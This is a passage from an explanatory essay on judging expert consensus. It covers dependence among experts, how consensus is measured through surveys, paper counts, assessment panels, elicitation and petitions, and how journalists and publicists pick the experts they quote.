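Dependence among experts can make the majority's evidence weaker than the minority's. Suppose seven of the eight experts who endorsed the claim would have repeated the eighth's view whether or not it was true, while the two who denied it were independent. The evidence would then amount to one endorsement against two denials, and the viewer who started at 50% should fall to 30%. The rule of thumb misses this because it spreads the dependence evenly over all ten experts. Goldman gives the example of creationist scientists coming to outnumber evolutionary scientists. He would not advise an outsider to switch sides, because he thinks creationists are less reliable and depend more on their leaders.

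An accurate expert can still be redundant. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn asks three friends for the answer to a logic problem and adopts whichever answer most of them gave. If each friend is right 70% of the time and they work separately, then by Condorcet's calculation Dawn is right 78% of the time, more often than any of them. But someone who has already heard all three friends can predict what Dawn will say. Similarly, a scientist who always sides with most colleagues is a good choice if we can ask only one person, but should not count as an extra vote in a poll that already includes those colleagues.

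### Followers who choose well

Several philosophers think Goldman was too quick to dismiss followers. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) rejected the principle that completely dependent opinions never add evidence, and gave a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his argument with the example of a weather forecaster. If many sensible people who know her record rely on her forecasts, that is a reason to trust her forecast for tomorrow, because they may be good judges of meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology.

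Suppose an outsider thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin. The outsider then expects her forecasts to be right 70% of the time. Suppose also that a follower cannot forecast anything himself, but would follow 80% of good forecasters and only 20% of worthless ones. Learning that he follows this forecaster raises the probability that she is good from 50% to 80%. If the outsider had no prior opinion about the weather, the probability that her forecast is right rises from 70% to 82%.

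So Coady is right that a follower like this adds evidence, but the example does not refute Goldman's equation. An outsider who is unsure about the forecaster should expect the follower to repeat true forecasts more often than false ones, because true forecasts are more likely to come from good forecasters. The follower is therefore not a non-discriminating reflector. Even a million followers cannot raise the probability that the forecast is true above 90%, because they can only establish that the forecaster is good, and good forecasters are wrong 10% of the time.

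In a related argument from 2013, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey distinguished followers who parrot a source from those who depend on it autonomously, by checking that it is reliable, watching for reasons to doubt it and comparing its claims with what they already know. She argued that autonomous followers add evidence even if their belief rests entirely on someone else's word. Those who parrot a source add none, but in her view they are not forming beliefs rationally, so they are not the equals of the experts they copy.

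Barnett tests this with two students in a logic exam, Beth and Chad. Chad checks Beth's answer before copying it, and if it is wrong, he has a 50% chance of correcting it. If Beth is right five times out of six and Chad never changes a correct answer, an answer they share is right about 91% of the time, compared with 83% for Beth's answer alone. Lackey's conclusion holds in this case because Chad might have disagreed.

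In another version, Chad copies Beth's answer without checking it, but has satisfied himself that she is good at logic. Barnett agrees that this gives an outsider more reason to trust Beth. But the evidence comes from Chad's assessment of her, and it would be just as strong if he fell ill and missed the exam. Once the outsider knows about the assessment, Chad's copied answer adds nothing. By Barnett's general test, a second opinion adds nothing to the first if someone who knew the circumstances could have predicted with certainty that the two would agree.

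This distinction helps with petitions. If the lung doctors who signed Köhler's appeal examined his argument, each signature is a partly independent check. If they trusted him as a former president of their society, the signatures are mainly evidence of his reputation among lung doctors, which viewers could already infer from the office he had held. A newspaper found the arithmetic error, which suggests that few of the signers had checked the numbers.

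Coady also discussed information cascades, which economists had studied. Imagine scientists who announce their views one at a time, each with private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. If the first two agree, a third whose evidence points the other way will sensibly join them, since two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that will do the same for the same reason. A hundred scientists could then agree, but an outsider would have only the evidence of the first two, which is enough to raise the probability that their shared view is right from 50% to 84%.

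Each person in the cascade is more likely to be right by joining it, but the public loses the evidence that the other 98 could have supplied. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself is still an appropriate ideal for experts, even if the rest of us often do better to rely on others.

### Miller's conditions

An outsider can rarely trace who influenced whom. The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed a more practical approach in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), which is to ask what best explains the agreement. Researchers may agree because they have found the answer, but they may also share a bias or have closed ranks against a common opponent. Miller argued that knowledge is likely to be the best explanation under three conditions:

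- **Social calibration:** The researchers mean the same thing by their terms and share basic assumptions and standards of evidence. Otherwise they may agree on a sentence while believing different things.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** The consensus seems to rest on several kinds of evidence, obtained by different methods, that point to the same conclusion. This makes it unlikely that one faulty method or one lucky result explains the agreement.
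- **Social diversity:** The people who agree differ in background and interests. They might include men and women, or researchers in both universities and industry. A prejudice or financial interest that only some of them have is then a poor explanation.

Consilience and diversity both make it less likely that everyone is making the same mistake, which the formula represents as a low correlation. But neither can replace the other. For example, a very diverse group of researchers can still go wrong together if they all analyse the same flawed data set. Calibration is harder to assess, because an assumption that helps scientists understand one another can also cause shared errors. Goldman's worry about field-wide bias applies here too.

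Miller's conditions also take some knowledge to apply. Solomon, in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, holds that laypeople can and should critically evaluate how experts reach a consensus, while Levy would probably answer that they lack the expertise to do so. Who is right may depend on the condition. An outsider can often learn from a review article whether the evidence comes from one method or several, and can look up who employs the researchers. But judging whether two methods are really independent takes a specialist.

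### Why some dissent can strengthen the case

Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a large majority of experts with a few dissenters is often better evidence for a claim than unanimous agreement. When everyone agrees, an outsider has more reason to suspect groupthink, by which he means that after a majority formed, virtually all the other experts adopted its view without examining the evidence. His historical example is the N-ray, a form of radiation that the eminent French physicist René Blondlot claimed to have discovered in the early twentieth century. Several other French physicists then reported seeing N-rays, though the rays did not exist.

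Dellsén illustrates the argument with a field of 100 experts. The outsider already knows that at least 51 of them accept a theory, and thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink. If there is no groupthink, each of the other 49 experts decides independently, with a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. On these assumptions, the theory has the most support when 95 of the 100 accept it. Complete agreement supports it only about as much as acceptance by 86.

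Even if the theory is true, 49 independent judges who each have a 90% chance of accepting it will all accept it only about 0.6% of the time. They are about 32 times as likely to split with exactly five dissenters. So if all 100 experts agree, the outsider must compare two unlikely explanations, independent agreement and groupthink, and groupthink becomes a serious possibility even though it seemed negligible at 1%.

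*When consensus acquits* reaches a similar result for courts. It models a bench of judges who may have been compromised, in which case they would agree whether or not the defendant is guilty. Someone who sees the votes but doesn't know whether the bench was compromised should not treat a unanimous verdict as strong evidence of guilt.

Dellsén limits his argument to theories that experts could plausibly get wrong. Agreement among all geologists that the Earth is round should not make anyone less sure of it. In his example, unanimity still raises the probability that the theory is true, but by less than a consensus with a few dissenters does.

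In an earlier paper, *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Dellsén also argued that disagreement among experts on some questions in their field can be a reason to trust them where they agree. People who distrust climate scientists sometimes point out that the scientists disagree about matters such as whether warming recently paused. But a field with low standards would probably have reached agreement on those questions too, so open disputes suggest that its members are hard to convince.

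The argument works only if such disputes are more likely in a field whose consensus is justified by its evidence than in one whose consensus is not. If 80% of fields with a justified consensus have such disputes and 40% of other fields with a consensus do, learning about the disputes doubles the odds that the consensus is justified. But the disputes must not undermine the consensus itself. Dellsén mentions a 1956 report in which a panel of American geneticists gave agreed estimates of the mutations that radiation would cause. The panel did not reveal how far its members disagreed about how uncertain the estimates were and how to calculate them. Dellsén suggests that scientists need not hide disagreements from reasonable readers, but a dispute about how to calculate a figure is also a reason to be less sure of it.

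### One field with 95% agreement

Suppose that 100 researchers study whether a common food preservative damages the kidneys, and 95 of them believe it does. Setting aside how anyone obtained this count, suppose again that each researcher is right 70% of the time. If they were all independent, a margin of 90 would leave almost no doubt that the preservative damages the kidneys. In practice the margin is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how the researchers came to agree.

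In one version of the field, Miller's conditions hold. The researchers all define kidney damage as the same measured loss of function. Their evidence comes from animal experiments, hospital records in several countries and a comparison of towns before and after a ban. Some of them work for food companies, which would prefer the preservative to be safe. If the correlation between the researchers is 0.1, they count as about nine independent experts, and their 95–5 split raises a 50% probability to 99.9%.

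In the other version, all the evidence comes from one set of patients, most of the researchers trained in the laboratory that collected it, and some count any change in a blood test as damage. If the correlation is 0.5, the hundred researchers count as about two independent ones, and the same split raises the probability only to 82%. In both cases, a newspaper could truthfully report that 95% of specialists agree.

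We can use Dellsén's model to work out whether the evidence would be stronger if the last five researchers agreed as well. For this example, we invented two figures, assuming that groupthink would produce complete agreement half the time and exactly five dissenters 2% of the time. The table shows how confident an outsider who started at 50% should be, and how much that depends on the accuracy of researchers who judge independently.

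| Chance that each independent researcher judges correctly | 95 of 100 agree | All 100 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 68% |
| 99% | 62% | 99% |

The top row fits a difficult question that we would expect a few competent people to get wrong. The effect of a preservative on the kidneys is probably one. The bottom row fits an easy question, such as whether kidneys filter blood. If five specialists denied that, it would be so surprising that an outsider should wonder what was going on in the field.

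The low figure of 68% also depends on the strong assumption that researchers either judge completely independently or follow the majority blindly. A large, well-run trial could convince all 100 of them, and an outsider who knew about it would have no reason to find their unanimity suspicious.

The five dissenters are reassuring only if they show that researchers in the field feel free to disagree. If they publish in the same journals as everyone else and keep their jobs, that is some evidence that the other 95 could have dissented too. But if the preservative's manufacturer pays all five, the money could explain their dissent, and an outsider can learn little from it about whether researchers without such support would dare to speak up.

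## How scientific consensus is measured

In a real field, someone would have to find out that 95 of the 100 researchers think the preservative is harmful. A figure like 95% depends on the question and on who or what the denominator includes. Five methods are in common use, and only the first two produce such a figure.

| Instrument | Who or what counts | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Scientists who reply | Do you agree with this statement? | A percentage of replies |
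| Literature count | Published papers | Does the paper accept the claim? | A percentage of papers |
| Assessment body | A panel of specialists | What does the published research show? | A jointly worded verdict |
| Structured elicitation | A small group of specialists | How large is this quantity, and how sure are you? | A range of values with probabilities |
| Signed statement | People who sign | Will you put your name to this text? | A number of signatures |

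### Surveys of scientists

The philosopher Peter Vickers wants a standing poll of the world's scientists. He learned early how much the results depend on the wording of the question. According to Coda Story, in June 2022 he asked scientists at Durham University whether they agreed that colours exist only in the mind. He expected a consensus, but his colleagues argued about what the question meant, and the answers were nearly worthless.

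A year later, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues surveyed scientists about a claim that hardly any scientist disputes (*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, 2024). Thirty coordinators, mostly philosophers of science, invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, nearly always by emailing people at their own institution. The scientists worked in physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences or health sciences, and almost all had a doctorate or a similar qualification. They rated one statement, that "science has put it beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

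Within four weeks, 6,807 of them (33.9%) had replied, and 93.2% of those agreed or strongly agreed. The other 6.8%, about 460 people, chose "neutral" or one of the two kinds of disagreement. Many chose "neutral", which suggests they felt they lacked the expertise, according to *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* (2026), a news report in *Science*. But field made little difference overall, and physicists agreed 93.5% of the time, slightly more than the average. If lack of expertise were the main reason for not agreeing, agreement should have been lower among people far from medicine.

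Location mattered more. At CONICET, Argentina's leading public research institution, only 78% agreed, and Mexico's national university was also an outlier. Vickers and colleagues suspected that the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" had lowered agreement, because it can sound awkward to scientists in both countries. Many Argentine scientists have also taken courses in the philosophy of science, and the coordinator had introduced herself as a philosopher, so some may have thought she was testing their grasp of philosophical subtleties. In December 2023 the team wrote to 577 CONICET scientists again, this time asking whether they agreed that scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 143 who replied, 142 agreed and one was neutral. The second group was small and may have included different people, but the 21-point rise was probably due more to the wording than to any change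 of mind.

Some scientists will decline to endorse almost any statement, for reasons largely unrelated to the evidence. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some respondents believe nothing in science is beyond doubt, some enjoy being contrary, and some answer carelessly or as a joke. Others may have picked "strongly disagree" because it came first. One participant explained that a virus triggers the disease but lifestyle and other illnesses also cause it.

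The team therefore treats 93% as a baseline. If a similar survey about climate change, with the same demanding phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", also found 93% agreement, that should count as a solid consensus. But the Argentine result suggests that the highest agreement a survey can reach depends on its wording, so the 93% baseline shouldn't be applied to a survey with a simpler statement. Durham University left the phrase out of its press release and announced that 93.2% had agreed that a virus causes COVID-19. More respondents would probably have agreed with that simpler statement.

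The two thirds who did not reply are another source of doubt. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 replies and 93.2% in the final count, so only about 89% of the 2,302 people who replied later agreed. People who answer only after a reminder may resemble those who never answer. If about 89% of the nonrespondents also agreed, the figure for everyone invited would be about 91%, which would hardly change the conclusion.

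Low response rates can distort a survey more when people who care about the question are more likely to answer. In *Biomedical researchers’ perspectives on the reproducibility of research*, Moher (2024) reports that 72% of participants saw a reproducibility crisis in their field, meaning that too many published results fail when others repeat the work. But only 7% of the 23,234 researchers invited gave usable replies. If those who believed in a crisis were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be 56%, and if they were three times as likely, it would be 46%. Low response rates are common in this kind of research. Vickers and colleagues cite 25% for the leading survey on climate change and 14.8% for one on the origin of COVID-19.

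Researchers also disagree about how broad a range of scientists to survey. John Cook, a psychologist who studies the climate consensus, told *Science* that surveying too many kinds of scientists could undermine the results, since agreement about climate change is higher among climate scientists than among earth scientists in general. Vickers replied that a narrow list can bias the sample and miss minority opinions that later become mainstream. The choice hardly mattered for the cause of COVID-19, because the evidence was so widely known. For a technical question that only a few specialists have studied, Cook is probably right, because a broad survey would mostly measure what other scientists have heard.

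Vickers's group has since surveyed narrower communities. In April 2025 astronomers reported possible signs of life on a distant planet, K2-18b, and Reuters called it the "strongest evidence yet". Eight days later the group emailed 1,270 astrobiologists, chosen because they had been lead or corresponding authors in one of three specialist journals or had spoken at a conference. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2026) report in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life* that 6.6% of the 496 who replied agreed that scientists had probably found life there, 65.3% disagreed and 28% were neutral. In September, after NASA announced a possible trace of ancient life in a Martian rock, 15.1% agreed that scientists had probably found it, 44.6% disagreed and 40.3% were neutral. Yet Vickers, Taylor and McMahon report in *Do aliens exist?* that 86.6% of astrobiologists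 in an earlier survey by the group thought that at least basic life probably exists somewhere beyond Earth.

The neutral answers are hard to interpret. In an article for ScienceAlert, Vickers explains that a neutral scientist may find the evidence inconclusive, have intermediate confidence in the claim, or think it too speculative to judge. Excluding the neutral answers raises agreement from 6.6% to 9% for the planet and from 15% to 25% for the rock.

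Vickers and colleagues also converted the answers into probabilities, for example by treating "disagree" as a 25% chance that the claim is true. The average was 28% for the planet and 41% for the rock. Other plausible conversions gave averages from 25.5% to 34.3% for the planet and from 39.4% to 43.8% for the rock. Astrobiologists were clearly more persuaded by the Martian evidence, but neither average is precise.

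The polling network has grown. According to C-SCOPE, the centre at Durham that runs it, more than 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists on the list have provisionally agreed to take part between 2024 and 2027. The centre's results since the pilot have come mainly from astrobiologists, and it does not appear to have published a survey of the whole network.

### Counts of published papers

Researchers can also count positions in the scientific literature instead of surveying scientists. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) published the best-known count, *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*. They collected the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011 that matched the phrases "global climate change" or "global warming". Volunteers rated whether each abstract accepted that humans are causing global warming. Of the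 abstracts, 32.6% endorsed this claim, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position.

The same ratings can give very different percentages.

| What counts as agreement | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing the claim | All abstracts | 32.6% |
| Endorsing the claim | Abstracts that take a position | 97.1% |
| Not rejecting the claim | All abstracts | 99.3% |

Cook and colleagues used the second row, which became famous as the 97% consensus. Leaving out abstracts that stated no position is fair if their authors hold similar views to the other authors. That is plausible, because scientists seldom use a short summary to restate what their colleagues take for granted. The team also invited authors to rate their own full papers. By these ratings, only 35.5% of the papers stated no position, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed the claim. This suggests that many abstracts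 stated no position because they were short. But only about 14% of the authors replied, and they may not be representative of the rest.

Critics reached a figure of 0.3% from the same abstracts by counting only those that explicitly attribute most of the recent warming to humans, as a share of all 11,944. In a comment reprinted by Ikon London Magazine, they complained that Cook and colleagues had excluded most of the abstracts and used three definitions of consensus interchangeably. By the critics' standard, almost no scientific claim would have a consensus, since few biologists write in an abstract that they accept evolution. Their complaint about definitions is stronger, because the 97% figure also includes abstracts that state only that greenhouse gases warm the planet, not that they caused most of the warming.

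It also includes papers on the effects of warming or on ways to reduce emissions, if their authors assumed a human cause. Many of these authors are not experts on what causes warming. They may have accepted what climate scientists told them, in which case they are like Goldman's followers and their papers add little evidence.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, instead counted papers that take no position as part of the consensus. They looked for sceptical papers among 88,125 climate papers published since 2012. They found four in a random sample of 3,000, and 28 in a separate search of the whole collection for keywords that sceptical authors favour. They concluded that more than 99% of the literature accepts human-caused warming, but this is a share of all publications, including those that take no position.

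The abstracts in the 2013 study would have scored 99.3% by that rule, so most of the apparent rise from 97% to over 99% comes from the change of method. Some of the rise may be real, since openly sceptical abstracts fell from 0.7% of the total to about 0.1%, although the two teams collected their papers differently.

Universities tend to omit these distinctions when they announce the results. In the Cornell University news article *More than 99.9% of studies agree*, Ramanujan (2021) described the work as a survey of 88,125 studies, though the team had examined only the random sample and the papers selected by keyword. According to India Education Diary's *Public hugely underestimate scientific consensus on climate change*, King's College London later stated that 99.9% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate, but that figure appears to be the share of papers.

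Counting papers and counting scientists can give different levels of agreement. Suppose 90 scientists in a field accept a claim and publish ten papers each, while the other ten reject it and publish one each. Then 99% of the papers support the claim, but only 90% of the scientists do. The sceptics may publish less because their work is poor or because reviewers are prejudiced against it, and a count of papers doesn't show which.

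### Assessment bodies

James Ladyman, a philosopher of science at the University of Bristol, doubts that polls suit science. He told Coda Story that scientists reach agreement through conferences, meetings and publications, and that their opinions do not all carry the same weight. According to Ladyman, an institution that needs an official view usually asks a small committee to investigate and report rather than holding a vote among its members.

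The best-known body that works this way is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and other organizations nominate specialists, and the panel's elected leaders choose the authors from these nominees. The authors assess published research rather than doing new research for the report, and they revise their drafts in response to comments from outside experts and governments. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications and received about 78,000 comments. They called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

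The panel gives some of its words fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. This is the panel's confidence in a claim, not the share of scientists who agree with it. The panel's confidence could be the same whether all its authors were 90% sure or some were certain and others had serious doubts.

An assessment reflects the state of the evidence better than a poll does, because its authors have to read the studies and defend their wording to reviewers. But they also have to agree on a text, and governments approve the summary line by line, which favours cautious statements. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors thought too little was known to estimate it.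 The summary stated the exclusion, but anyone who saw only the range would have underestimated how uncertain the specialists were.

On climate change, a survey of scientists, a count of published papers and an expert panel's assessment all show strong agreement that humans are warming the planet, so one faulty method of measuring opinion is unlikely to have produced the result. But the three are not independent evidence of human-caused warming, because the scientists who answer the surveys also write the papers, and the panel members read those papers.

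### Structured elicitation

Governments sometimes need a number that no study has established, such as how much the ice sheets will raise the sea by 2100. Structured elicitation is a set procedure for getting such estimates from a small group of specialists. In the Delphi method, they answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually over several rounds. The philosopher Miriam Solomon told *Science* that people who have to talk to each other sometimes change their views. That can correct mistakes, but the final answers are no longer independent, and their agreement is partly a product of the procedure.

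The mathematician Roger Cooke (not the Cook of the literature count) developed a method that does not require agreement. It gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, and it works as follows:

1. The organizers write the real questions, along with perhaps ten to twenty test questions from the same field. They know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.
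2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers: a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance.
3. The organizers check how often the true answers fall into each of the four intervals that these numbers create. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.
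4. They also score how informative the expert is. Narrow ranges earn a higher score than wide ones, since anyone can capture the truth by giving an enormous range.
5. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight at all.
6. For each real question, they average the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

To score calibration, the organizers first measure how far the results depart from the ideal:

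discrepancy = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true answers that fell into an interval, p is the share that should have, and Σ sums over the four intervals. The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a discrepancy at least this large by chance. In this invented example, three experts answer 20 test questions and the cutoff is 0.05.

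| Expert | True answers in each interval, lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 45% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 55% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges and would sound the most authoritative in an interview. But half of the true answers fell outside those ranges, when only a tenth should have, so C gets no weight in the result. A's calibration is perfect, but B gets slightly more weight because B's ranges are much narrower and still fairly reliable.

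The method applies Goldman's idea of checking track records, and it avoids relying on status, which Burgman and colleagues found to be a poor guide to accuracy. It works only to the extent that the test questions resemble the real ones. An expert who is good at estimating last year's ice loss may be no better than others at predicting the loss in 2100. The organizers also choose the experts, often only a dozen or so, and could leave out a whole school of thought. The result is a weighted estimate, so an outsider cannot learn from it what share of the field agrees with it.

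### Signed statements

Petitions and open letters are the easiest way to measure consensus and the least informative. The organizers write a text, circulate it, and announce how many people signed. They rarely know how many scientists saw the text and decided not to sign, or how many would reject it if asked, so they usually cannot work out what proportion of scientists agree.

Vickers and colleagues discuss a list of more than 1,000 "scientists" who dispute the theory of evolution, collected by the Discovery Institute, an American organization that opposes the theory. The signers include mathematicians, surgeons and civil engineers. If all of these count as scientists, the world has at least ten million, and 1,000 of them make up 0.01%. The list is therefore compatible with a 99.99% consensus on evolution, and even 10,000 signatures would be compatible with a 99.9% consensus.

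The signatures do not prove that the consensus is that strong, either. Some people who agree with a petition never sign it, so the count sets a minimum for the number of dissenters but no maximum. A thousand signatures from ten million people would be just as compatible with an even split. We know from other evidence that most scientists accept evolution.

Whether 1% or 40% of ten million people dissented, a determined organizer could find 1,000 of them to sign a petition. The petition is about equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly change an outsider's estimate of the level of dissent. The COVID-19 survey shows how easily an organizer could collect the names. If 20,000 scientists answered a poll and 93% agreed, the other 1,400 would be more than enough for an impressive list.

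This applies to petitions on any side. In October 2020, thousands of scientists signed the Great Barrington Declaration on pandemic policy, and thousands signed the opposing John Snow Memorandum. The totals could not show which view was more common. Köhler's appeal was only a partial exception, because the public knew how many lung doctors had received it but not what those who didn't sign thought.

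A list of names can still be informative if the field is small and the signers are relevant experts. Vickers and colleagues accept that 500 highly relevant dissenters might be significant. They would be a majority in a field of 800 researchers. An outsider who sees a petition should look up what the signers work on, as Anderson did with the Oregon Petition, and find out roughly how many people do that work.

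## How journalists and publicists choose who is quoted

Researchers survey a field by writing to everyone on a list and counting the replies, but a reporter who needs a comment usually stops looking after finding one or two people who will give it. The public therefore hears mostly from scientists who are easy to find and quick to answer, and they may not be the relevant experts.

### From assignment to print

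Suppose an editor hears on a Sunday morning about a new study of the food preservative discussed earlier and wants an article by five o'clock. The reporter on duty has never written about kidneys. She needs a comment from an expert, and the table shows the steps from the assignment to the next time the subject comes up.

| Stage | What the reporter does | Who benefits | Connection with expertise |
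|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Leaves a few hours to find someone | People who are free on a Sunday | None |
| Contact list | Calls people the newspaper has quoted before | People who were helpful last time | Weak, since last time may have been about another subject |
| Press office or publicist | Asks for a suggestion | People whose employer or agent promotes them | Strong if the office chooses by research topic, weak if the expert is a paying client |
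| Request platform | Posts a question for registered sources | People who watch for such requests | Weak, unless the platform checks qualifications |
| Reply | Uses the first clear answer | Fast, fluent people with a firm opinion | Mixed, since explaining something clearly takes understanding but sounding certain does not |
| Publication | Cuts the answer to two sentences | People who make one simple point | Weak |
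| Next story | Calls the same person again | People who are already in print | No better than the first choice |

The Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, expects a reporter covering dietary guidelines alone on a Sunday shift to call someone already known for having opinions on the subject. According to research he reviews, journalists look for experts who are nearby, available at short notice, good at communicating and willing to state a clear opinion. One of the most important factors is whether other journalists have already chosen the same person.

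The preference for clear opinions is probably the most misleading of these. A kidney specialist who says the study was small and the risk depends on the dose may be giving the best available answer, but "throw it out" is easier to print.

The Danish political scientist Erik Albæk found that journalists sometimes need an expert to support a conclusion they have already reached, and Time adds that they can try another expert if the first does not help. A specialist who advises against reporting a study because it is too weak is especially likely to go unheard, since following that advice would leave the reporter without an article.

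A printed quotation serves as a kind of evidence. The media scholar Matt Carlson points out that a reporter who attributes a claim to a source does not have to establish whether it is true. Quoting an expert gives authority to both the newspaper and the expert.

Journalists often quote experts on subjects that have little to do with their own research. Time describes a study of Danish newspapers by Albæk and colleagues, which found that the use of researchers as sources increased sevenfold from 1961 to 2001. Over the same period, researchers went from explaining their own results to mostly commenting on politics and current events. Readers may not be able to tell from an accurate title such as "professor" whether the person quoted has studied the question.

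Journalists can choose well despite these habits. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found that in German coverage of COVID-19, journalists tended to choose scientists with a high level of relevant expertise, although earlier research had often found only a weak connection between expertise and being chosen.

### How visibility feeds on itself

The largest study of this process among those discussed here is *When scientific experts come to be media stars* (2023). Neresini, Giardullo and colleagues collected about 214,000 articles on COVID-19 that eight leading Italian newspapers published online in 2020 and 2021. They counted how often each of 774 scientists appeared in the 25,550 articles that mentioned at least one. The 25 scientists who appeared most often, about 3% of the total, accounted for roughly half of these articles. The true share is probably a little lower, because an article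 that mentioned two of them counted twice.

Holding an official position did the most to get experts into the news. Silvio Brusaferro, the president of Italy's national health institute and spokesman for the government's scientific committee, appeared in 1,031 articles, more than any other expert. He had appeared in only 14 during the previous ten years. Journalists had good reason to quote him whatever his research record, because readers needed to know what the government's advisers thought.

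Earlier fame also helped, even when it was unrelated to infectious disease. More than a quarter of the top 25 had already been highly visible in the decade before the pandemic. Roberto Burioni had become known in 2017 during a dispute over compulsory vaccination for children. Alberto Zangrillo had been the personal physician of Silvio Berlusconi, a former prime minister.

Scientists who were prominent in the first ten weeks of 2020 mostly remained so for the next two years. Some who had faded returned to the news for reasons unrelated to their research. Antonella Viola regained some visibility after receiving anonymous threats, and Pier Luigi Lopalco after resigning from a regional government. Well-known scientists were also invited to speak on other subjects. Neresini and colleagues mention distinguished scientists who gave the Italian media their views on the war in Ukraine and the Sanremo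 music festival.

If reporters favor people who have already been quoted, a little early luck can make one expert much more visible than another who is equally good. In a simple model, newspapers have quoted two equally good virologists once each. For every new article, a reporter picks one of them at random, with a probability equal to that person's share of all the quotations so far. After 100 more articles, every possible split of the new quotations is equally likely, from 100–0 to 0–100, and there is about a 51% chance that one virologist has at least 75 of them. If reporters tossed a coin each time instead, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million attempts.

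Real journalists are less mechanical than this, and in the Italian data some newcomers rose quickly. Andrea Crisanti appeared in eight articles in ten years, then in 733 in two. Among the top 25 scientists, the correlation between rankings by coverage before and during the pandemic is only about 0.3. That figure probably understates the advantage of earlier fame, because it leaves out scientists who never became prominent. But Neresini and colleagues cannot show that early coverage caused later coverage, since a scientist who explains things well would attract journalists in both periods.

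They also compared coverage with citation records and found no significant relationship within the top 25. The most cited of these famous scientists were not the most famous, but this result doesn't show how the group's citation records compared with those of the rest of the field.

Readers of a single newspaper heard from an even narrower group, because each paper had its own favourites. Only Brusaferro appeared frequently in all eight. The team suggests that newspapers prefer experts whose views fit their editorial line. If so, someone who reads only one paper may mistake the views of its chosen experts for the opinion of the field.

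### What publicists, press offices and science media centres do

Intermediaries help reporters find experts they do not already know. A university press office announces the university's new research and helps journalists find someone who can explain it. Science media centres, which are nonprofits in Britain, Germany and several other countries, collect comments from specialists when a scientific story breaks and send them to newsrooms. Publicists do similar work for paying clients, such as sending out press releases with quotations ready to print.

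Press officers and science media centers can help reporters find relevant experts. A reporter covering a story about a preservative may not know that anyone specializes in how food additives affect the kidneys, and the specialist may never have spoken to a newspaper. A press officer who knows both journalists and researchers can connect them within an hour, and can suggest experts journalists have not heard of. During the nitrogen oxides dispute, the German Science Media Center published international experts' assessments of a statement by lung doctors. A reporter whose only contact was a lung doctor could then quote people who had studied air pollution.

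But each of these intermediaries chooses from a limited group. A university office normally suggests someone from its own university, even if the best person works elsewhere, and it has more reason to promote the university's new study than to find a critic. A science media centre can search more widely, but only scientists willing to comment will reply. The commercial publicist has the narrowest choice. Readers seldom learn who arranged an interview.

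Interest groups have also learned to supply experts. Time reports that the Danish researchers Laursen and Trapp telephoned the press officers of 55 such groups, who said that conducting surveys and publishing reports brought the groups media attention and political influence. In three newspapers, think tanks and non-governmental organizations accounted for more than half of the appearances the researchers studied. These sources have obvious interests, but those from think tanks usually cited their own evidence, while independent researchers almost never mentioned their own research.

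On request platforms, a journalist posts a question, and scientists, companies and publicists compete to answer it. This can produce a good source whom nobody in the newsroom knew, but it also attracts people who want publicity and know nothing about the subject. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, reports that the American platform Qwoted had banned hundreds of agencies, executives and supposed experts. Some appeared not to exist, while others used AI to write their answers or commented on subjects outside their expertise.

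Reporters can also look for sources on social media, where they can see how many followers someone has. Burioni was active there, on television talk shows and in newspapers. The Italian study covered only newspapers, so it cannot show whether journalists found experts like him online or whether such experts gained followers because they were in the news.

### Experts who appear not to exist

Fake experts can be quoted repeatedly when nobody checks who they are. Waugh's *Named* (2026), published in January by the British trade publication Press Gazette, listed more than 50 apparently fake experts who had featured more than 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and online titles over several years. One, a psychiatrist who supposedly worked for a website selling sex toys, had appeared in the British media dozens of times. Three related companies that help people find tradesmen had supplied more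 than 20 others, who gave advice on everything from gardening to interior design. None of these supposed experts seemed to offer any way to book their services.

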